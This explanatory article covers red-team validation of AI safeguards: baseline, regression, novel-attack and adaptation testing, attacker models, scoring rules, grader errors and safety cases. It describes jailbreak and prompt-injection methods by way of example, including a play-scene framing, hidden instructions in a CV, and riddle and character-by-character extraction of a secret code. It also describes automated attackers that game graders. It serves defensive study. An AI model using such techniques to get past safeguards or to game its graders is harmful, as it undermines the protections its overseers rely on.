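# Red-team validation of AI safeguards: baseline, regression, novel-attack and adaptation testing

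## Safeguards, red teams and the four kinds of test

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Safeguards range from training a model to refuse harmful requests to closing a user's account. A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. In red-team validation, the team attacks the safeguards, and the developer, a government or a customer uses the results to judge whether the safeguards work. Much of what the public learns about this work comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.

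A red team's failure to break a system is easy to misread. The team may have spent an afternoon on a list of old tricks, or skilled attackers may have worked for months. What the result means also depends on which safeguards were switched on and whether the attackers could see the system's replies.

### What a safeguard consists of

Most deployed systems layer several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a typical list for GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and detection of abuse after it happens, with action against abusers.

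Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many examples of requests it should decline, or by rewarding it for declining them, until declining becomes its ordinary response to such requests. The same network that writes the refusal could have written the harmful answer, with no separate check, which helps explain why rewording a request can sometimes switch the model from refusing to answering.

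A classifier is a separate model, or a small detector inside the main one, that flags harmful inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that read users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block information that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Every classifier needs a threshold, and Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but frustrates more legitimate users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic retrained a classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model after outside researchers reported a way past it. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during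 routine coding. Any score against attacks therefore needs to be reported with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack.

Account-level monitoring works more slowly. Anthropic notes that classifiers that review conversations afterwards can be larger and more accurate than live ones because they don't face the same limits on time and computing power. Developers can use the findings to ban accounts or fix the live classifier. They can also treat accounts differently from the start. OpenAI, for example, makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

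Readers of a test report need to know which of these layers the red team faced. In the jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testers attacked the main model without the production safeguards, so the figures there measure only trained refusals, not the classifiers. Monitoring is probably the easiest layer to leave out, since a red team with permission to attack has little reason to fear a ban. Anthropic planned to test this layer in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, by running its monitoring on participants' traffic and counting how many participants it identified.

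### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a school's homework assistant may explain a topic but must not write a pupil's essay. A pupil asks it for a play scene in which a character reads out a finished essay on the causes of the First World War, and the assistant writes the scene, including the essay.

If that framing works for one essay and little else, the jailbreak is narrow. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak. Users could attach the same text to almost any forbidden question, on cyberattacks, weapons or sexual content, and get an answer.

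The difference had large consequences in June 2026, when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic argued that the technique was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In late June, CNAS still described the severity as contested. Knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is not enough to judge how serious the jailbreak is.

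In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, turning the model against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in its design marks the CV as data rather than instructions. Closing accounts may deter a jailbreaker, but it does nothing here because the candidate never logs in to the recruiter's system.

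### Where red teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems. AI developers borrowed the practice from computer security. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

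Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have misapplied red teaming, which began as a way of questioning a plan before anyone had committed to it. Companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a model they have already built. This is a fair criticism of how they decide what to build and what to guard against, but it applies less to validating a safeguard, which has to exist before anyone can test whether it holds.

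A red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants in a workshop on AI testing that CSET held in December 2024 acknowledged that red teaming had no agreed best practices.

### How testing a model differs from testing ordinary software

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so a programmer can reproduce a bug from the input that triggered it. A language model usually draws each token at random from a set of weighted options, so an attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Because one refusal is weak evidence that an attack will keep failing, testers have to repeat the attempt and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet a stated definition of success.

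An attack success rate depends heavily on how it is defined. In its own automated tests of prompt injection, OpenAI found that Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, counting each query separately, for an attack success rate of 0.21%. The same system card gives a rate of 8.5% from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, on a benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks. Gray Swan's figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0021)^15, or about 3%, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. The rest must come from differences in the attacks or the set-up, and my guess is that curated attacks are harder to resist.

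Nobody can list all the inputs either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible messages of twenty tokens, and real attacks can run to many pages. Ordinary software also has endless possible inputs, but programmers can often make a whole class of them harmless at once. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. David C explains that programmers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database never treats typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C doubts that they ever will. Filters that block known bad phrases are not enough, because an attacker can always rephrase. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

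So testers sample. They try some attacks out of an unlimited supply, and the worth of the result depends on how they chose them.

### The four tests

Three things can stay fixed or vary in a test: the attacks, the safeguard, and the feedback that the attacker receives.

A **baseline test** is a first measurement of a safeguard against known attacks. Testers run the same fixed attacks once with the safeguard and once without it. The attacks usually form a static attack set, a collection that does not change in response to the safeguard, and the attacker gets no feedback. CSET suggests that tests of a model's defences should perhaps always include an unguarded version, because otherwise a tester cannot tell whether the safeguard blocked a harmful answer or the model had none to give.

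A **regression test** repeats earlier attacks after a change to see whether the safeguard has become weaker. The attacks again stay fixed and the attacker gets no feedback, but the test compares the system before and after the change. The change may be outside the safeguard, since a new underlying model can weaken an unchanged filter.

In a **novel-attack test**, the safeguard stays fixed and the red team tries attacks that the developers did not use to build or tune it. An old technique still counts as novel if the developers did not use it this way. The attackers do not need feedback and can write every attack in advance.

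An **adaptation test** also keeps the safeguard fixed, but the attacker sees how it responds and revises the attack. Of the four tests, this is the closest to what a determined outsider would do, and static tests tend to overstate robustness by comparison.

Novel-attack and adaptation testing overlap in real exercises, since people looking for new attacks naturally read the replies as they go. The two are still worth separating because their failures need different repairs. If an unfamiliar attack succeeds on the first try, the safeguard's coverage is too narrow. If only a persistent attacker succeeds, the coverage may be decent, and the problem may be that the replies reveal too much or that attackers can keep trying without penalty.

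| Test | Question it answers | False conclusion if testers skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How much does the safeguard stop that the system without it would let through? | The system gave no harmful answers, so the safeguard must be working. |
| Regression | Does the safeguard still stop what it stopped before the change? | Last version's results hold for this version. |
| Novel-attack | Does the safeguard stop attacks that its developers did not prepare for? | A good score on familiar attacks means good protection in general. |
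| Adaptation | Does the safeguard hold against someone who learns from each failure? | An attack that fails once has failed for good. |

In an invented example, a furniture shop's customer-service assistant must never give customers the staff discount code. The assistant is trained to refuse requests for the code, and a filter checks its replies for it. For the baseline test, the shop's testers try tricks that have worked on other assistants, such as posing as an employee. Some get the code with the filter off, but none do with it on. When the shop moves to a newer model, the testers repeat the same tricks as a regression test. Posing as an employee now works, because the new model puts spaces between the code's characters and the filter only looks for the unbroken code. The shop repairs the filter and, for the novel-attack test, brings in outsiders who have never seen the list of tricks.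 One of them asks for a riddle whose answer is the code, and gets it. After another repair, the shop runs the adaptation test, in which one tester spends a whole day with the assistant and reads every reply. Her first requests fail, but she notices that the assistant will correct a wrong guess even though it won't state the code, and by evening she has worked out the code character by character.

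### Labels differ between sources

The division into four kinds of test is a working one, and no standard appears to prescribe it. The Astra system card contains all four, but only regression testing goes by the same name. OpenAI's "static" jailbreak evaluation is close to a baseline test, except that it compares Astra with earlier models rather than with an unguarded Astra. Half of its prompts come from an attacker program that OpenAI had kept out of training, so that half is a novel-attack test. The "multiturn" evaluation is an adaptation test, because its attackers adjust their strategy to the model's answers. OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training too, so the evaluation is also a novel-attack test.

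The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process and lists red-teaming exercises, static evaluations on existing datasets and automated evaluation with AI as kinds of evidence. These categories differ partly in who or what does the attacking, and an automated attacker could be used in any of the four kinds of test.

Names for the attacks vary too. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and uses "indirect prompt injection" when the instructions arrive in outside material. OpenAI also counts users' own attempts to override the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, though many people would call them jailbreaks. According to CSET, people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing a system to find out what it can do, so a report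 of extensive red teaming may contain no attack on a safeguard.

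## Setting the requirement, the attacker and the scoring rule

Two teams can run the same attacks on the same model and publish different attack success rates because they disagree about what the safeguard must do, who is attacking it and what counts as success. Whoever commissions a test has to settle these questions before the first attack. Otherwise, testers tend to accept the testing software's defaults or decide after seeing the results.

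### From a policy sentence to a requirement

The UK AI Security Institute puts these decisions at the start of its five-step process:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep people from getting access at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
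3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and has outsiders collect some of that evidence or check it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The four kinds of test provide evidence for the third step and, when the developer repeats them, for the fourth, but they can't make up for a bad first step.

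The Institute illustrates a first step with a line from a usage policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. It rewrites the line as a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. This is an improvement because a red team can test whether the system stops users, which it can't do with a rule about what they are allowed to do.

It is still too loose, though. Read literally, it covers every user, however skilled, for all time. Since no model is likely to resist every jailbreak, every product would fail. The Institute recommends adding the attackers and the assumptions. An invented version with those filled in, along with a scoring rule, might run:

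> The attacker has no security training, an ordinary account, $1,000 to spend and 100 hours, and sees only the model's replies. Within those limits, the attacker cannot get usable help with more than two of these ten attack tasks. Help is usable if it has at least half the detail that the same model gives without safeguards. The safeguards block fewer than one in 200 harmless security questions.

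This requirement is useful because it is specific enough to dispute and test. A critic can object that 100 hours is too few or that the ten tasks are badly chosen, and a red team can find out whether the safeguard passes. It is also clear that the requirement doesn't cover stronger attackers. A professional criminal group could still take less than a day to break a system that meets it, so a developer worried about such groups needs a second requirement.

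Similar work is going on in studies of uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone who wants to do harm. Developers' safety frameworks commonly ask whether a model gives non-experts "material" help towards a weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes "material" to mean both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and sets separate criteria for who may take part in the study, which threat it covers and how to judge the model's contribution. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

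Many frameworks don't go this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer with listing ways to test its safeguards, but notes that it listed them only as possibilities. The developer also did not say what evidence would be enough to show that its safeguards against misaligned models (models that pursue aims nobody intended) were working.

### Who the attacker is

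An attacker's access to the model determines how much they can learn from a failed attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels. With full internals, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. With scores, the attacker can send inputs and see the probability of each possible next token, which helps them tell whether the model came close to complying when it refused. With outputs only, the attacker sees only the text, like an ordinary chatbot user.

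If a safeguard withstands attackers who see only outputs, that result applies to the current public product. The developer can't carry it over to a version that returns probabilities, still less to a model whose parameters anyone can download. A pass against attackers with scores or internals should also cover attackers with less access, but this depends on whether the attackers used their access well. Nasr and colleagues consider attacks that calculate from a language model's internals still unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text, so "tested with full access" can describe a weak test. People who hold the parameters can also retrain the model or run it without the classifiers, which tests of inputs don't cover.

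For prompt injection, testers must also say what the attacker can write to. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI that may change a single tool response, such as one web search result, or a few unimportant files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions. It gets a limited number of queries, and afterwards it sometimes sees everything the target model did. A model that resists this attacker might still fail against one that controls several search results at once.

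A red-team result also depends on what the attacker knows about the safeguard. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system works, because designs leak. Secrecy can give some protection. Knowing the design raised the success rate of one of Nasr and colleagues' attacks from 76% to 95%. But if the red team did not know the design, its result holds only while real attackers do not know it either. If a developer intends to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team needs that description beforehand.

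Skill, time and money are harder to specify. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. They want each red team member to be more competent than such a novice on average and to have at least the same resources, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget that they could spend on jailbreaks sold on black markets. To motivate their contractors, they pay a flat wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards. The contractors own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder would profit from a quick release.

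The attacker's budget determines what a test can show. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A successful attack showed that the defence was unsound, but not what resources an ordinary criminal would need to break it. If a safeguard survives 100 hours of attack, that team would need more than 100 hours to break it, but possibly only slightly more.

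Hours are also becoming a poor unit, because programs now do much of the attacking. The safety research group FAR.AI uses dollars instead. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, for each model and each kind of harm.

Readers of a report often have to guess which attacker the evaluators had in mind. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), automated tests, expert red teams and trials with human volunteers each build in different assumptions about the attacker, and evaluators could make their results easier to compare by stating whom they meant to model.

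### Scoring an answer against an unguarded model

Anthropic scores an attack by comparing the model's answer with what the attacker would have got from a model without safeguards. Checking only whether the model refused is cruder, because a model can comply and still produce something useless.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds a rubric for each forbidden question by putting the question five times to a helpful-only model, meaning one trained to be useful but not to refuse. A language model then extracts the key information from each answer, sorts it by topic and merges the five lists into the rubric. An automatic grader turns the attacked model's answer into plain English if the attacker has had it disguised, then counts how many of the rubric's topics it covers. The pass mark is based on the average number of topics that the helpful-only answers cover,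 usually about two thirds of the merged list.

Suppose that average is eight topics. In Anthropic's bug bounty, an answer had to cover at least half the average to succeed, which here means four topics. In Anthropic's later automated tests, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the average and no fewer than two topics, so two would be enough here, but another model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the question. An answer with three topics would therefore fail under the first rule but could pass under the second.

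The number of questions an attack must get answered is a second threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the half-detail rule, set eight questions, and called an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five. When the grader scores answers on a scale, the score that counts as a success is a third threshold. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5 and varied this threshold.

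| What the graders scored | Result under a looser rule | Result under a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 113 bounty reports on ten questions (Sharma and colleagues) | Half the unguarded detail: nine reports answered more than six questions | Full unguarded detail: no report answered more than five |
| Attacks on one classifier system, eight questions (Cunningham and colleagues) | More than five questions at half detail: 13 attacks | All eight questions at half detail: four attacks |
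| 1,040 answers marked from 1 to 5 (Wan and colleagues) | A mark of 3 or more: 4.6% success | A mark of 5: 1.3% success |

The models and attacks are the same in both columns. A developer who picked the scoring rule after seeing the results could choose whichever column suited it.

Half the detail is a cautious threshold for the bounty. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable, specific answers to the vast majority of their questions, and half an answer to some of them falls well short of that. The stricter figure in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from marking the same attempts more severely. Anthropic paid participants once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to aim for full detail, and Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic's later programmes added a small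 bonus for each answer that reached 75%.

The rule should also set how often the red team may consult the grader. Real attackers have no grader, and a novice often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so any feedback makes the test harder for the safeguard than a real attack would be. Clymer and colleagues describe three options. The most realistic is to penalise every wrong submission, because a wrong answer would set back a real attacker. The most cautious is to give the red team the correct answers in advance. They choose a middle option, which allows one submission without penalty at most every five minutes.

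### Why graders err and how attackers fool them

Most teams score answers automatically because there are too many to read. Some scorers search for refusal phrases, some are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and some are language models with written scoring instructions. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five wrote their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from someone else's dataset, classifier or scoring prompt.

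They then ran eight common graders on the same set of answers from two small open models by Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack success rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 according to HarmBench, a popular classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The choice between these two graders would probably determine which model a team reported as more robust. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference.

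HarmBench's classifier missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool missed many of them too, because it has no category for misinformation. It also flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels have a weakness too, since the paper's first author made them all.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels and found that, when the sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did on average only slightly better than chance. This is partly because the researchers, to save labour, labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. Graders do much better when the obvious refusals stay in. All eight of Wan and colleagues' graders agreed on 928 of 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 answers that the human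 labeller counted as successes were among the 112 on which the graders disagreed. The graders were therefore less reliable on the answers that decide the success rate.

Adding more graders does not reliably correct grading errors either. For several types of request, the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Attackers can make grading errors worse, sometimes unintentionally, by retrying until the grader reports a success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One widely used attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it was the strongest attack before correction for false alarms and the weakest afterwards.

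Automated attackers also learn to exploit the grader. One of Nasr and colleagues' programs found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, which showed nothing about the defence under test. In Anthropic's bounty, many of the best-scoring reports likewise came from people who had reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that gained marks for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that grading, rather than the classifiers, was the weakest part of their set-up. Even replies consisting only of punctuation can fool a grader. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which concerns grading for correctness rather than harm, GPT-4o accepted such replies up to 35% of the time.

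For these reasons, someone has to read the answers the grader marks as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand. A team with too many to read can check a random sample and multiply the reported success rate by the fraction that are real. If a grader reports a 40% success rate and 55 of 100 sampled successes are real, the corrected rate is 0.40 × 0.55, or 22%.

That correction removes false alarms but doesn't recover successes the grader missed, which are the worse error for a safeguard. So the reader also needs to check a sample of the answers graded as failures. Suppose a grader flags 20 of 1,000 answers as successes, all correctly, and a reader finds one real success among 100 of the remaining 980. The best estimate is then about ten missed successes, which would raise the total by half. An estimate based on one find is very rough, but it is a good reason to read more.

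Human labellers also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues point out that a labeller who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of a country they don't know. They advise teams to report the labellers' expertise, the marking prompt, the grader's version and the cutoff, and to consider using more than one grader when comparing models or attacks.

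### When the jailbreak damages the model

An attack can get past every safeguard and still get the attacker little useful help. Elaborate disguises, such as having the model read and write in a cipher, can make its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for this loss in quality.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Each question has four choices, so the second attack left the model not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Someone attempting a dangerous procedure with many steps would get wrong instructions for most steps and would often have no way of noticing.

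The loss in performance is therefore worth measuring for every jailbreak a red team finds. The tester uses the jailbreak to ask the model harmless questions with known answers, then compares the score with the model's normal one. A jailbreak that cuts the score by more than half is a less urgent problem than one that leaves it unchanged.

Relying on the loss before measuring it would be a mistake. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks against five Claude models on five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. On the same proportional scale, the two attacks on Opus 4 had reduced its score by 56%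 and 34%. The strongest attack they tried, an automated one, reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

The capability a model retains after a jailbreak matters more than how much it loses. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark, so an attacker may do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker model used freely.

These averages may understate the loss, because all five benchmarks were multiple-choice and the damage was greater on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on a meaningful loss when they argue that a model is safe to release, and the trend across models supports this advice.

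### From attacker effort to a release decision

If a red team reports that it needed 60 days to get the help it wanted, someone still has to decide whether 60 days is enough. One way to decide is to use a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines this in the words of the UK Ministry of Defence as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer can base the argument on the model's inability to do the dangerous thing at all, but if the model can do it, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

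Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the AI Security Institute, wrote an example of the second kind in May 2025. Their imaginary developer's main claim is that, with its safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, T, which could be measured in yearly deaths or financial damage. The developer sets T beforehand by putting numbers on the risk levels in its own safety framework.

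Experts first choose a set of harmful requests to represent one route to harm. Each red teamer tries to get as many of them answered as possible, and the developer plots the number of answers against the time the red teamer spent getting past the safeguards. The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the work. Red teamers learn when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds the time a second team needed to get around the ban to their total time.

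An uplift model then turns time into risk. For any scenario, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm that a successful attempt does, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long would-be attackers keep going. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

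The red team's result enters through p(t). An attacker who needs answers to 200 requests and can use five a day would take 40 days with an unguarded model. If the red team's curves show that getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only on day 100. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 40 days but only 5% for 100, the safeguards would remove five sixths of the people who would otherwise have got that far. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of a 60-day delay depends on how long attackers persist. It would be ample against people who give up after a month but might achieve almost nothing against a patient group.

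The developer keeps testing after release and promises to act within a month if the estimate climbs towards T, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

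Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. Several of these assumptions look difficult to make cautious enough.

The model treats attempts as independent, and each red teamer's curve shows how much effort one person needs to get past the safeguards. But one person can find a jailbreak and post it, which reduces the effort for everyone at once. The simulation was meant to cover this, but it assumes that the leak doesn't change the number of attempts. A famous jailbreak could well attract people who would never have tried otherwise. If attempts doubled, the total expected harm would double too, and the three months would shrink accordingly.

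Comparing red teamers with novices has a related weakness, because a red team that beats the average novice may still be worse than the best of many thousands of users, and that user may share what they find. In one of Anthropic's programmes, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some using substantial effort and automated tools.

The argument also depends on harm taking time. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as at least two weeks of work. That definition may suit some weapons, but it fits many cyberattacks badly, because a few answers in one afternoon could be enough for the attacker. A promise to respond within a month would do little to prevent those attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem.

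The model accounts for an attacker's time but not their money. An attacker with $30,000 could spend some of it on an automated search and save weeks of their own work, so a curve based on human hours may overstate how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The developer could correct for this by letting the red team use the same tools on the same budget.

FAR.AI found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between developers and between kinds of harm, and warns that an attacker refused by one model could try others. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, a developer can truthfully say that its own product adds little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Two developers could each make this argument about the other's model, and both safety cases would pass. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker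 models could find the same software vulnerabilities. That argument may have been correct, but a regulator would want to know the total risk as well as each company's addition to it.

Finally, a and D come from expert judgement, and the result is proportional to both. If each could plausibly be ten times higher than the experts' best guess, the estimate could be a hundred times too low, even if the red team measured its hours carefully. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that a developer who makes every guess pessimistic will "cry wolf" and hold back products that are safe enough. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the developer publishes its guesses with the result, so that outsiders can try other values of a and D and see whether the release decision changes.

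## Baseline testing: how the safeguard does against known attacks

Once a team has settled the requirement, the attacker and the scoring rule, it can run the baseline test, counting how many known attacks succeed against each version of the system. The work is mostly bookkeeping, but published results often omit one of the counts, which makes the others hard to interpret.

### The procedure

1. Collect the attacks from published papers, code repositories, online forums and earlier tests, and pair each one with the harmful requests in the requirement. Copying attacks word for word makes the test too easy, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI took the mechanism of each public technique and wrote a fresh version.
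2. Run the attacks on the model without safeguards. A developer can use a helpful-only model for this.
3. Add the safeguards one layer at a time, for example refusal training, then a classifier on the input, then a classifier on the output. Run the same attacks after each addition.
4. Run the attacks on the complete system, set up exactly as customers will get it. The connections between layers can fail too. Sharma and colleagues discovered that a fault in their set-up had sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.
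5. Leave every threshold where it was and send harmless requests through the same versions. Count the refusals, and record how much delay and computing cost the safeguards add.

Only the developer can switch layers off, so outside testers usually have to skip steps 2 and 3.

### Why the undefended rate matters

Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed against a safeguard. The safeguard is excellent if nearly all of the attacks would have worked on an unguarded model, but if only 1% would have worked, it stopped only half of those.

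Sharma and colleagues published the full comparison for a random 10% sample of the prompts from their bug bounty:

| Version of the system | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the unguarded successes that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | 100% |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 13% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

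Even with no safeguards, 84% of these prompts failed, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. A safeguard that did nothing would therefore have appeared to stop 84% of attacks. The last column is a fairer measure because it counts only the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The complete system stopped about 97% of those, and refusal training contributed very little to that result.

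A layer's measured contribution depends on when testers add it. If two layers catch the same attacks, whichever comes first appears to provide all the protection, so it's worth testing each layer alone as well. Suppose refusal training alone lets through 50% of attacks and a classifier alone lets through 10%. If their failures were unrelated, the two together would let through 5%. If testers measure 9% instead, most attacks that get past the classifier also get past refusal training, and combining the layers adds less protection than it would if their failures were unrelated.

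Testers also need to know where each attack stopped. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak filters by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), separates the share of attacks that pass the filter from the share that succeed. An attack can pass the filter and still fail because the model refuses. A team that records only final successes might credit the filter for attacks that the model refused.

### False refusals at the same settings

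Testers have to measure the attack success rate and the false refusal rate at the same threshold settings. The version of the classifiers that participants attacked in Anthropic's bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so its success against the participants is weaker evidence about a saleable system than it first appears.

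For the later version, Sharma and colleagues fixed the acceptable number of false refusals first. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with chatbots
- at most 5% refusals on single questions from WildChat
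- at most 5 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Baseline tests need both ordinary traffic and harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. Ordinary traffic shows what most customers will experience, but it contains few such questions. A biology filter could block almost no requests about recipes and holiday plans, yet block so many harmless biology questions that the model is useless to biologists.

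Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same kind of harm, then combines the two results into a single score that gives refusals more weight. A combined score is convenient for ranking, but a buyer would want both results because very different products can get the same score. With invented weights of two to one, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers 40% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%.

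### The automated evaluation of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, also published in January 2025, is a good example of a developer's baseline test. They trained small classifiers on chemical-weapons material and put them around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had refusal training. The attacks aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions and combined techniques from published papers, Anthropic's own red teaming, and transformations such as translation and ciphers. The researchers removed any attack that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so every remaining failure was at least partly due to a safeguard.

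They also set aside 5,681 attacks built from techniques they had not used to train the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to below 5%. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

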